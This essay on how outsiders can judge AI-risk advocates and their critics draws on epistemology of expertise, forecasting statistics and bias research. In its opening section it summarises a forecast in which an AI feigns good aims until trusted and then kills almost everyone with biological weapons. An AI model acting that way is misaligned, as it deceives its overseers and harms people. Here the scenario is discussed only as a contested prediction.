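# Judging AI-risk advocates: what ability, credentials and motives show about their claims

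## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI-risk advocates are people who argue publicly that advanced artificial intelligence may cause human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The term applies whether or not they are right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, thinks it virtually certain that AI will kill everyone, according to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is just as prominent on the other side, calls most of the advocates' scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Most readers lack the training or the time to check either man's work, so they ask instead how clever the speaker is, what he has studied, whether he was right before, and what he stands to gain.

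### The claim and the people

Roughly, the advocates claim that companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at nearly every kind of mental work, that they may succeed within years or decades, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system has the aims its makers intended. They warn that a system with other aims, and with more skill than any human at science, planning and persuasion, might take the resources people live on or remove the people who could switch it off, and that by then nobody could stop it. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025, gives a concrete version. In the darker of its endings, an AI behaves well until its makers believe it has the aims they intended, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) quotes the forecast in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* in order to dispute it.

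Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Garfinkel judges that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, did more than anyone to develop and popularise the concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology and has put the chance that it destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio began campaigning the same year. LeCun says he is not worried, and runs an AI company. These facts come from Alexander (2026), *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, is himself an advocate. He co-wrote *AI 2027*,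 and his estimates of the chance of extinction range from one in five to one in three. Pinker, a Harvard professor, wrote sceptically about such scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

People on both sides have won the same prize, so prizes don't settle the dispute. Professional training doesn't separate Alexander from Pinker very well either, since Alexander is a psychiatrist and Pinker is a psychologist.

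People have argued since at least 2010 about whether to trust AI-risk advocates. That year a member of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, asked why he should believe the institute's claims. Yudkowsky replied that the man's smart friends would turn out to fall far short of the forum's standards of rationality. *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a post on the same forum, treated this as an appeal to intelligence and objected that brilliant people have often been badly wrong outside their own fields. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had appealed to rationality, not intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute's case in 2012 and later came to take the risk seriously. In 2022 the dispute turned to past predictions, when Garfinkel urged people not to defer to Yudkowsky more than to other able people who had studied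 the subject for a long time. By autumn 2026 the dispute had reached the general press, and much of it concerned motive. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) recounts that within days Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, was calling the affair a "psy op", and a researcher was tracing the funders that advocates and AI firms had in common. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) countered that industry insiders with motives of their own were promoting the attacks. Meanwhile, Pinker had declined Alexander's challenge to a debate, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable.

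### Truth, reasoning and deference

An outsider might want to know whether an advocate's claim about AI risk is true, whether the reasoning for it is good, or whether to defer to the advocate. These questions can have different answers. Deference means moving one's belief towards someone's view because they hold it, without checking their reasons.

Suppose a village wants to know whether its old bridge will bear a loaded lorry. An engineer with thirty years of sound verdicts studies the drawings, does the sums correctly and says yes. But the drawings contain a misprint, and the bridge would fall. The villagers had good reason to defer to her and her reasoning was good, but her answer was false. A man who has dreamt of the bridge collapsing says no. He is right, but he has no grounds for his answer, and nobody should take his word about the next bridge. Then a schoolgirl measures the beams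 and finds that they are eight millimetres thick, not twelve as shown in the drawings. Her reasoning is good and her conclusion is true, but the villagers have no reason to defer to her about bridges. They don't need to, because anyone can check her measurement.

Critics of AI-risk advocates usually make one of two charges. The competence charge is that a speaker lacks the ability, knowledge or training to judge the question. The bias charge is that a speaker's errors lean one way because of motive, loyalty or selection, however able the speaker is. The alleged bias is often motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Someone who reasons this way is sincere, so proof of sincerity does not answer the charge.

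Advocates make both charges against sceptics too. Whichever side makes it, a successful charge gives the listener a reason to put less weight on the speaker's word, but not a reason to believe the opposite. If Yudkowsky's opinion turned out to be worth nothing, a listener should return to what he would have believed without hearing it, and that belief might still be alarming.

### The novice and the two experts

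In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described the outsider's problem in the form that philosophers now discuss. A novice must choose between rival experts without being able to check their work. He has no opinions in their field, or none he trusts enough to use, and he lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

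Some philosophers concluded that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons can only trust the experts blindly. Goldman disagrees, and compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good her eyesight is. In the same way, the novice may have reasons of his own for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other.

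Goldman defines experts by the truth of their beliefs, not by their reputation. An expert holds more true beliefs about a field, or fewer false ones, than the great majority of people do, has the skill to answer new questions in it, and meets some minimum standard. Thomas Grundmann, in a later essay also called *Experts*, objects that even a refined version of this definition would count as an expert a man who knows no mathematics but has a mathematician friend to supply every answer. He prefers to define experts by the evidence they hold and their skill in reasoning from it. He keeps the minimum standard and illustrates it with Franz Gall, who judged personality from the shape of the skull. Gall was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way. Possibly nobody yet meets the minimum standard on the question of whether AI will kill everyone. In that case, the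 novice is choosing between two people who are not experts on that question, whatever else they know.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, without claiming that the list is complete.

**Arguments.** The novice can watch the two sides argue. Many of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people inside the field can judge whether they are true. But the novice may notice that one expert rebuts all her opponent's evidence while her opponent leaves hers unanswered, and the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman worries that novices will mistake polish for knowledge, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses respond quickly and smoothly whether or not they have mastered the subject. Pinker refused Alexander's challenge for a similar reason, saying that formal debates "select for zingers and gotchas".

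**Agreement by other experts.** When a second expert who is at least slightly reliable agrees with the first, how much a novice's confidence should rise depends on how the second expert reached that view. Goldman works this out with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose expert X would believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. Learning that X believes it doubles the odds, so a novice who began at even odds moves to two to one, or about 67%. If Y is equally reliable and formed her view independently, her agreement doubles the odds again, to four to one, or 80%. If Y instead believes whatever X believes, she would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so her ratio is one and the novice should stay at 67%.

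Y need not be a slavish follower for this to happen. She may agree with X only 40% of the time, and her agreement still adds nothing if she is as likely to follow X into error as into truth. The condition for her opinion to count is

P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false).

She can meet this condition by running her own experiment, or by testing X's reasons against objections that X never considered. A guru's thousand disciples do not meet it, and neither do a thousand people repeating one rumour. So Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists. He accepts that near-unanimity among partly independent experts is good evidence, but says a modest majority may be no evidence.

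A novice can use **appraisal by third parties**, asking what people who know the field think of each expert. Credentials are one form of this appraisal. A credential is a mark of standing given by others, such as a degree, post, publication or prize, and a novice can use it because someone competent has presumably examined the holder. But examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods, and who accept the propositions, that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential therefore partly reflects agreement with the people who awarded it, and it is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, where Dawes found credentials plentiful and real expertise doubtful.

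**Interests and biases.** If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other. Interests can also bias honest people. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Distortion may not explain the whole gap, since companies may also choose to fund analyses of drugs they expect to do well. A novice can often get information about interests more easily than any other kind, but it helps less when both experts have something to gain, as they often do. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its findings to attract funds. An outsider can hardly detect such a bias, and it also undermines the evidence from agreement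 and credentials.

A person's **track record** is the full set of their past checkable predictions, both hits and misses. Goldman thinks it may be the novice's best source of evidence. He argues that novices who cannot judge a field can still check some of its experts' predictions, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can become checkable by everyone later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. A person who repeatedly gets such things right, especially where there were thousands of possible answers, is probably not guessing. Where people attach probabilities to their predictions, one can also check their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Claims held at 70% should come true about 70% of the time.

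Track records can also support the other evidence. Experts who have proved themselves can train and vouch for others, which gives a novice some ground for trusting credentials and majorities. Goldman worries that novices may not have access to these records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness has done in the past. The advocates' central prediction also could never be recorded as correct, because nobody would be left to record it if it came true. Any track record must therefore consist of smaller predictions that they and their critics made along the way.

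### When the speaker is relevant

People who bring up an advocate's credentials, interests or track record are often accused of arguing ad hominem. An ad hominem argument cites something about a speaker as a reason against what the speaker says, which is not always a mistake. Yap (2013), in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, defines the fallacy as an irrelevant personal attack used in place of an answer to the opponent's argument, so the main task is to decide which facts about a speaker are relevant.

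That depends first on what the speaker has offered. Someone who offers an argument gives listeners premises and a conclusion to check. A listener who has checked every step learns nothing more about the conclusion from the speaker's degrees or bank account. In probability terms, the checked argument "screens off" the facts about the speaker. Attacking the speaker at that point is the fallacy. Testimony is different because the witness's word is itself the evidence. The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* gives the example of a defence lawyer who brings up a witness's tax fraud. He commits no fallacy, because the jury has to decide whether to trust her.

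Even when someone is giving testimony, a fact about them counts against it only if the fact is relevant to what they are testifying about. The lack of a university degree is little reason to doubt a mechanic's advice on a car, but more reason to doubt someone's word on a scientific result. Some attacks are entirely irrelevant. Pinker recalls that Malcolm Gladwell opened a public debate by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Yap argues that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make fallacious attacks seem effective even to listeners who recognise that they are irrelevant, so pointing out the fallacy may not undo the damage.

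Yudkowsky's lack of a degree therefore does not refute an argument he has written out. It is one of many things that can fairly be weighed when someone offers his near-certainty as a reason in itself for fear. Garfinkel made this distinction when he recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and warned only against inferring too much from the fact that Yudkowsky believes the conclusion. The same distinction applies to sceptics such as LeCun. His ties to his company do not refute his arguments, but they do affect how much reassurance anyone should take from his lack of worry.

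Most public arguments rely partly on testimony. An advocate might say that developers cannot reliably tell what goals a model has acquired, that training sometimes produces goals nobody intended, and that a far more capable model would therefore be dangerous. Outsiders can judge for themselves whether the conclusion follows, but they are probably taking the two premises on trust, so the advocate's training, record and interests are legitimate evidence about those premises. A critic makes a relevant point about the advocate if she names the premise she doubts and explains why he would be likely to get it wrong. If she can show only that he is odd or rich, she has not answered the argument.

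## Charging inability and charging bias: how the two differ

A critic who doubts one of an advocate's premises may think the advocate knows too little to get it right, or has reasons to want the answer he gives. Football shows the difference. A spectator who never learned the offside rule makes wrong calls for both teams in every match, and makes fewer once somebody explains the rule. A devoted supporter who knows the rule perfectly is wrong mainly about close calls involving her own team, and nearly always in its favour. She isn't lying, because she believes she saw the player onside, but explaining the rule to her again doesn't help.

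Someone who lacks ability should make scattered errors on many topics, and knowledge would correct them. Bias should produce errors that lean one way, cluster where the person has a stake, and persist after he learns more. If an AI-risk advocate simply doesn't understand the technology, he should sometimes underrate what a system can do as well as overrate it, and he should give up a mistaken premise when an engineer explains the mistake. If he is biased, nearly all his mistakes should make AI look more dangerous, though his judgement on matters far from his cause may be excellent. When the engineer refutes one premise, the advocate will soon find another that supports the same conclusion. A biased sceptic behaves the same way, except that his mistakes make AI look safe.

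None of these signs is decisive alone. A cook whose scales read fifty grams heavy errs in the same direction every day without any motive, and she stops when somebody tells her. So a critic who finds that a person's errors run in one direction still has to show that they track the person's interests or persist after correction. Even persistence is ambiguous, because someone with several good reasons for a belief will also keep it after losing one of them.

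### Two forecasters with nearly the same error

Statisticians have a formula that separates errors that lean from errors that scatter. They measure the gap between each of a forecaster's estimates and the right one, square the gaps, and average them. The result, the mean squared error, always splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the distance between the forecaster's average estimate and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between her estimates and their average, and its square root is the spread. The formula holds because each error is the sum of two gaps, one from the estimate to the forecaster's average and one from that average to the right answer. Squaring the sum produces a cross-term, but it averages to zero because the gaps above the forecaster's average cancel the gaps below it.

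Suppose that the right estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, given everything anyone knows today, is 10%. Forecaster A's answers average 40%, with a spread of 5 points, and Forecaster B's average 10%, with a spread of 30 points. Because percentages stop at zero, B can average 10% with so wide a spread only by saying 0% nine times in ten and 100% the tenth time.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 40% | 10% |
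| Spread | 5 | 30 |
| Bias² | 900 | 0 |
| Variance | 25 | 900 |
| Mean squared error | 925 | 900 |
| Mean squared error of the average of 100 such people | 900.25 | 9 |

A single forecaster like A misses by about as much as one like B, but averaging many forecasts helps only with B's kind of error. Averaging the answers of *n* people whose errors are independent divides the variance by *n* and doesn't change the bias. The average of a hundred forecasters like B therefore comes within about 3 points of the right answer, while the average of forecasters like A stays 30 points too high no matter how many there are.

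Averaging the Bs' answers works only if they err independently. If they read the same blogs, so that the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, the error of their average falls only to about 455. Selection can cause a larger error. If a hundred people like B each answer once, about ten will say 100%. If only those ten write books about AI, the public will hear from ten authors who all say 100%, which is 90 points too high, although none of them had a motive to exaggerate. If only people who said 0% appear on television to reassure viewers, the public will hear from people who all give an estimate that is too low. The bias charge therefore covers selection as well as motive and loyalty.

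A listener usually has much less to go on than this table. He hears one number from one person about something that has not happened. If the number is 40%, the speaker may be A, or he may be someone who says 40% one time in four and 0% otherwise, which averages out at the correct 10%. The example stipulated that 10% was correct, but in a real case nobody can look the figure up. If the right estimate is 40%, then A has no bias and a critic who always says 10% has a bias of 30 points. Waiting for the outcome would not help much, since an event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. So a listener cannot tell from Alexander's estimate alone whether he is biased upward, has made a random error, or is right.

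### How real forecasters go wrong

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, say that separating bias from noise for a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". It becomes possible with forecasts of many events, and they built the BIN model to do it. The model's third component is information, which they included because forecasts can vary for a good reason.

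Satopää and colleagues explain information, noise and bias with an example in which forecasters predict the chance that a fair coin will land heads twice in a row. A forecaster who knows neither result should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, which the researchers call information. A forecaster who mistakes the result of some unrelated toss for the first one will also say 0% or 50%. His forecasts vary just as much as hers, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who knows neither result but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, and that error is bias.

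For real events, the model imagines adding up every signal that bears on whether the event happens. The event happens if the total, Z\*, is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading, Z, of the signals she has seen, and

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z with Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z with Z\*

To estimate these quantities, Satopää and colleagues have to assume that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise, because anyone who knew would correct for them.

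The data came from a forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The analysis used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days and for which "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. It focused on forecasts made 30 days before the answer came. The organisers randomly assigned some participants to a course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate each other's forecasts. Each year they also put the most accurate 2%, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own.

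Removing all noise would have cut the typical comparison group's error score by about 50%, removing all bias by about 25%, and supplying all the missing information by the remaining 25%. The course had a section on avoiding biases such as overconfidence, but it improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Less noise lowered their error score by 6.2%, and less bias lowered it by 0.8%. Working in teams did reduce bias, perhaps because the organisers had told teams to question each other's views. Superforecasters were the least noisy, the least biased and the best informed.

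These shares suggest that someone who knows only that a forecast was wrong should suspect noise before bias. People tend to do the reverse. As Satopää and colleagues point out, it is easy to explain bias by "character flaws in the forecasters", such as hubris or favoritism, while random error has no such explanation. But the proportions could be quite different for AI risk. The tournament's questions had answers within months, its participants knew they would receive scores, and few of them can have had careers that depended on questions such as Serbia's candidacy. Most groups in the tournament also put too high a probability on change, but that finding doesn't show that people who predict an AI catastrophe do the same. The researchers could measure the bias only because they knew how often change occurred, which was about 19% of the time, and nobody has such a figure for AI catastrophes.

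The model also separates overconfidence from upward bias, which critics of confident advocates often confuse. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise. An overconfident forecaster says 95% where he should say 75%, and 5% where he should say 25%, so he is too high on some questions and too low on others. A forecaster with an upward bias is too high on both kinds. If a critic thinks Yudkowsky is far too high when he calls extinction virtually certain, either fault could explain it. To find out which, she would need to check whether he also gives too high a probability to things he considers unlikely, or too low a one.

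In a second paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied the model to methods of combining forecasts. They found that simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, as the table above would suggest. They add that nobody can estimate bias from one-off forecasts without outcomes, because bias is measured against how often such events really occur. Very wide disagreement shows that some noise is present, at least in a version of the model that leaves out bias, but this inference fails when the disagreement is between two camps that may be biased in opposite directions. So the average of many people's estimates of AI risk is probably less noisy than a single estimate, but it still contains any bias those people share.

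Statistical bias does not need a motive either. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a BIN analysis of language models trained to forecast with different reward formulas. One formula improved the forecasts most by reducing bias, another by increasing information. These models have no salaries or reputations to protect, yet their forecasts could still be biased. A critic who has measured statistical bias in a person's forecasts must still show what caused it to support the charge of bias.

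### An argument about one man's competence

Commenters on a 2025 MIRI fundraising post argued about Yudkowsky's competence. One critic wrote that he has no education, training or research experience in deep learning, and that some experts in the field say he misunderstands its basics. The critic argued that this matters because no argument can show that every imaginable kind of advanced AI would be deadly, so a case for near-certain extinction must rest on specific assumptions about how the technology works. According to the critic, Yudkowsky's case requires deep learning to differ from human thinking in a way that makes extinction 99.5% likely, and the whole debate depends on whether it does.

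A defender of MIRI replied that someone with credentials can be found to say almost anything, and that "some experts think vaccines cause autism". He said people who want to defer to experts should look at the balance of opinion, which he described as fairly split. He added that many respected figures, including some who disagree with Yudkowsky on a lot, think Yudkowsky knows enough to be worth hearing. He trusted Hinton, who has reservations of his own but does not dismiss Yudkowsky for lacking some technical skill. He also found the split itself alarming, since nuclear physicists do not disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor. Another commenter, who also took the risk seriously, said that expert opinion was irrelevant to him. In his view, the case was already convincing between 2005 and 2015, when most experts dismissed it.

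The critic called the defender's reply a motte-and-bailey, a retreat from a bold claim to an easily defended one when the bold claim is attacked. The question was whether Yudkowsky understands deep learning, and experts' disagreement about the danger of AI does not settle it. Someone can believe that deep-learning AI might be a grave danger within twenty years and also that Yudkowsky cannot follow the technical issues. As far as the critic knew, Hinton had commented only on Yudkowsky's general warnings. The critic invited anyone to name a prominent deep-learning expert who had vouched for Yudkowsky's technical competence.

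The critic was right on this point, because Hinton's alarm is evidence about the danger and at most weak evidence about what Yudkowsky knows. The invitation was also a fair test, because one good citation would have been enough to pass it. But the defender had a point too, since Hinton's estimate would stand even if the critic showed that Yudkowsky knew nothing about deep learning. The competence charge weakens the case for near-certainty more than the case for worry, because near-certainty depends on getting many technical details right, while a person can reach an estimate of 10% partly by admitting how little anyone knows.

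Later in the same exchange, the critic switched to a charge of bias. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong on a subject outside AI and had never admitted it, and that perhaps no evidence would change his mind when he stood to lose face. The critic also told the defender that he could not be expected to agree, since he might lose his job if he did. After that, the critic could attribute any disagreement from the defender to his employment.

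### From "uninformed" to "biased"

The psychologist Emily Pronin has studied why arguments tend to take this turn. Her 2006 paper, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, starts from naive realism, people's assumption that they see the world as it is. Someone who assumes this expects other reasonable people to agree with him once they have the same facts. When somebody disagrees, he first wonders whether that person is missing information. If the person has the information, he concludes that the person must be biased. This feels to him like a deduction, but it depends on the unstated premise that his own view is simply what the facts show.

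Pronin collects several findings that fit this account. American students who opposed the President's decision to invade Iraq saw more self-interest in it than supporters did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, students rated their peers as more biased the more those peers' views on how to respond differed from their own.

People are much slower to see bias in themselves than in others, which Pronin calls the bias blind spot. Travellers at an international airport said they were less prone to a list of common biases than the other people there that day. In another experiment, participants took a supposed test of social intelligence. Those told they had done well thought the test more valid than those told they had done badly. When the experimenters then described this bias, participants were more willing to admit that it might have affected another participant than that it might have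 affected them. Pronin attributes much of this to misplaced faith in introspection. People look into their own minds for a biased motive, do not find one, and conclude that they are unbiased, although bias mostly works without their awareness. If she is right, an advocate or a sceptic who reports that he has searched his conscience has given his listeners very little evidence that he is unbiased.

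Learning about a bias does not necessarily remove it. Pronin reports that people who learn how little introspection can reveal stop claiming to be less biased than others, but she leaves open whether they then correct their judgements. *I AM Being Fair* suggests that correction is hard. In its experiments, the researchers led participants to favour people they liked, explained this bias to them, and asked them to correct for it, but the participants failed to do so.

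Believing that an opponent is biased also changes how people treat him. Kennedy and Pronin (2008), in *When disagreement gets ugly*, found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and that this perception helps explain why they respond more aggressively. To test whether the perception caused the aggression, they prompted some participants to see their adversaries as biased. Those participants responded with more conflict, which made them look more biased and less deserving of cooperation. Each side's behaviour thus gives the other more evidence of bias, even if neither was biased at the start.

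Some evidence shows which fault people more readily find in their opponents, though it comes from American party politics. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022), in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*, ran four studies with a total of 1,660 participants. In one, 481 liberals and conservatives rated how many people on each side had various bad traits, from 1 (almost no one) to 7 (almost everyone). They gave their opponents an average of 4.44 for unintelligence and 3.67 for immorality, and both camps showed the same pattern. An earlier Pew poll suggested the opposite order. It asked people to compare the other party with the average American, and 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral, while 36% called them more unintelligent. The order therefore seems to depend partly on how the question is asked.

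Hartman and colleagues counted "not smart" as a trait of "unintelligence", but also "irrational", "don't appreciate facts" and "can't be reasoned with". A brilliant person engaged in motivated reasoning would score highly on the last three. Under "immorality" they put bad intentions, which a sincere but biased person does not have. So the studies show that people distinguish stupidity from wickedness when they judge opponents, but not that they distinguish inability from bias. The MIRI exchange suggests that someone can easily slide from one of these last two charges to the other.

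### Persons, ideas and Bulverism

By the autumn of 2026 Alexander and Pinker were arguing about whether anyone had made a personal attack. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate and wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another post he complained that Pinker's main contributions had been to say, or boost others who said, that advocates are "only scared of AI because we're male", that they are paranoid, and that people should laugh them out of the room.

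Pinker answered on 26 September that he had never criticised Alexander publicly, let alone called him names. He apologised for any unintended offence, called Alexander's brilliance enviable and his integrity inspiring, and stood by the word "preposterous". He wrote that between rationalists, "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". Alexander replied on 6 October that he would deal with Pinker's arguments first and then move on to "directly impugning your honor". In the part on arguments, he said that Pinker had repeatedly underrated AI progress and was now "just being stubborn". Pinker titled the opening section of his November essay "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had imagined asking him on stage after reading Pinker's sentences back to him.

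In Alexander's first complaint, "preposterous" describes a claim, while "paranoid" describes a believer and explains the belief by something wrong with him. Pinker can call a claim preposterous while thinking highly of the person who makes it, as he says he does. His distinction is therefore sound, but it does not settle the complaint, which was about advocates as a group and about other people's remarks that Pinker had passed on. He could have helped spread explanations like "paranoid" without insulting Alexander. Alexander's "stubborn" also explains a belief by something wrong with the person who holds it, though he at least offered it after his evidence that Pinker had been wrong.

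In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary thinker, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he doesn't need to refute an opponent, only to assume the opponent is wrong and explain the error. The remark that advocates fear AI because they are male has almost exactly the same form as Mrs Bulver's reply.

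Lewis explained the mistake with the example of a man who adds up his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to do the sum, because studying the man's psychology can't show whether his answer is right. His wishes are relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help explain the error. Likewise, in the example of A and B, nobody can say that A's estimates are 30 points too high without a right answer to compare them with, and a Bulverist assumes that answer from the start.

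Lewis, however, was thinking of people who could do the sum when he gave this rule. A novice who has to rely on testimony may still fairly ask about motives first, and commits Bulverism only if he then treats the claim as refuted.

### Which charge to press

A critic who wants to lower people's trust in one speaker will usually do better to accuse him of incompetence than of bias. She can point to a particular mistake, and others can check whether it is one. The speaker can defend himself by showing that he understands the point. Because the accusation can be refuted, people learn something about the speaker if it holds up.

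The charge of inability works on one speaker at a time, and it fails once evidently able people hold the view. Nobody can plausibly say that Hinton and Bengio worry because they do not understand deep learning, and an advocate cannot attribute all scepticism to ignorance while LeCun is a sceptic. If the members of a large group were merely unable to judge the question, their errors should scatter, and some of them should be far too calm. A critic who believes that the whole group errs in the same direction therefore has to explain why. The members might share a false premise, share a motive, or have come together because they already agreed. If the problem is a false premise, the critic can argue against it without mentioning anybody's character. In the other two cases, she is making the bias charge.

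The great advantage of the bias charge is that it can apply to able people. It is also very hard to refute. If the accused denies that he is biased, his accuser can reply that biased people always do, and Pronin's findings make the reply plausible. A good argument from him may only show that he rationalises skilfully. He can also accuse his accuser of bias, because almost everyone who cares about AI has something at stake in it. Johnston made this countercharge against critics of AI-risk groups, but conceded that many of those groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. A listener who applies the charge evenly will discount both sides' word and have to assess their arguments.

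A critic can make a charge of bias easier to check by naming the motive and saying what pattern of belief it would produce. Alexander does this with the claim that AI companies talk about extinction to boost their stock. If that were true, experts without ties to the companies should be less worried than experts with ties, and company leaders should have started giving warnings only once they had companies to promote. He argues that neither is true, and anyone can check his evidence. If he is right, he has ruled out the commercial motive, but not loyalty to a movement or the wish to have been right all along. A critic who proposes one of those motives instead should also say what pattern it would produce, for instance that people who join the movement become more worried even when they have learned nothing new about AI.

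## When the argument can be judged without the speaker

A listener who gives little weight to either side's word can still judge their arguments. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky explains why a good argument can make the speaker's standing almost irrelevant. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. Arthur, a listener, reasonably believes the geologist and doubts the boy. He then asks both for their full technical case. If the two cases are equally good and the references check out, the geologist's fame should now make little difference to Arthur.

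Someone who has fully understood an argument has little reason to ask about the speaker's standing, but knowing the speaker's standing does not remove the reason to ask for the argument. If two physicists make surprising claims, and one gives a careful argument while the other relies on leaps of faith, the first claim is more credible, and learning that the two have the same credentials does not narrow that difference.

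### Why a checked argument replaces the expert's word

Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a garden sprinkler. The pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is running, and the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance that the pavement is slippery at 9%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, whether or not they know it is night. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

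Arguments and experts form a similar chain. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to come round to it:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

An outsider who hears that an expert believes something reasons backwards along this chain. He infers that there is probably a good argument, and from that he infers that the claim is probably true. If he can inspect the argument himself, he no longer needs the first inference. In symbols,

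P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument).

Suppose a claim initially has a 50% chance of being true. The chance that a good argument for it exists is 80% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The chance that an expert endorses the claim is 90% if there is a good argument and 30% if there isn't.

- A reader who learns only that the expert endorses the claim has to consider both ways that could happen. If the claim is true, the expert endorses it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If it is false, the figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The reader should move to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42), or 65%.
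- A reader who learns only that the argument is good should move to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.
- A reader who learns both should also say 80%. Given a good argument, the expert endorses the claim 90% of the time whether or not it is true, so the 0.9 cancels.

These figures assume a reader who never mistakes a bad argument for a good one. Suppose instead that he judges arguments correctly only 70% of the time. When he thinks an argument is good, he should now be only 62% confident in its conclusion, and learning that the expert agrees should raise that to 72.5%. The expert's opinion matters again because it helps him judge whether he has misread the argument. The table gives the results for readers of different ability.

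| How often the reader judges arguments correctly | Belief after judging the argument good | Belief after also learning of the endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 62% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

The expert's endorsement matters only to the extent that the reader's own judgement is unreliable. It should add 15 percentage points to the confidence of a reader who is only guessing and nothing to that of a reader who is never wrong. If a reader who is right 70% of the time thinks an argument for AI risk is bad, his confidence in the claim should drop to 38%, then rise to about 54% if he learns that a competent expert accepts the claim. These figures assume that the reader and the expert make their mistakes independently. If the same turn of phrase would fool them both, the endorsement should count for less.

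In a companion essay, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky advises getting as close to the question as possible. His example is the Wright brothers' claim that their plane would fly. People who went by reputation would have sided with Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of the age, against two bicycle mechanics. Those who could follow calculations would have asked both sides for theirs, and Yudkowsky suspects that Kelvin had only incredulity to offer. Anyone who watched the plane take off would have needed neither the calculations nor Kelvin's opinion.

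The Wrights are a favorable example for outsiders, because they turned out to be right. Plenty of other inventors designed flying machines that never flew, and a spectator who could not follow the calculations would have done well to bet against all of them. Nobody can usefully wait to see whether AI causes extinction, the way spectators could wait to see whether a plane flew. But people can observe whether some of the argument's premises hold in the AI systems that exist now.

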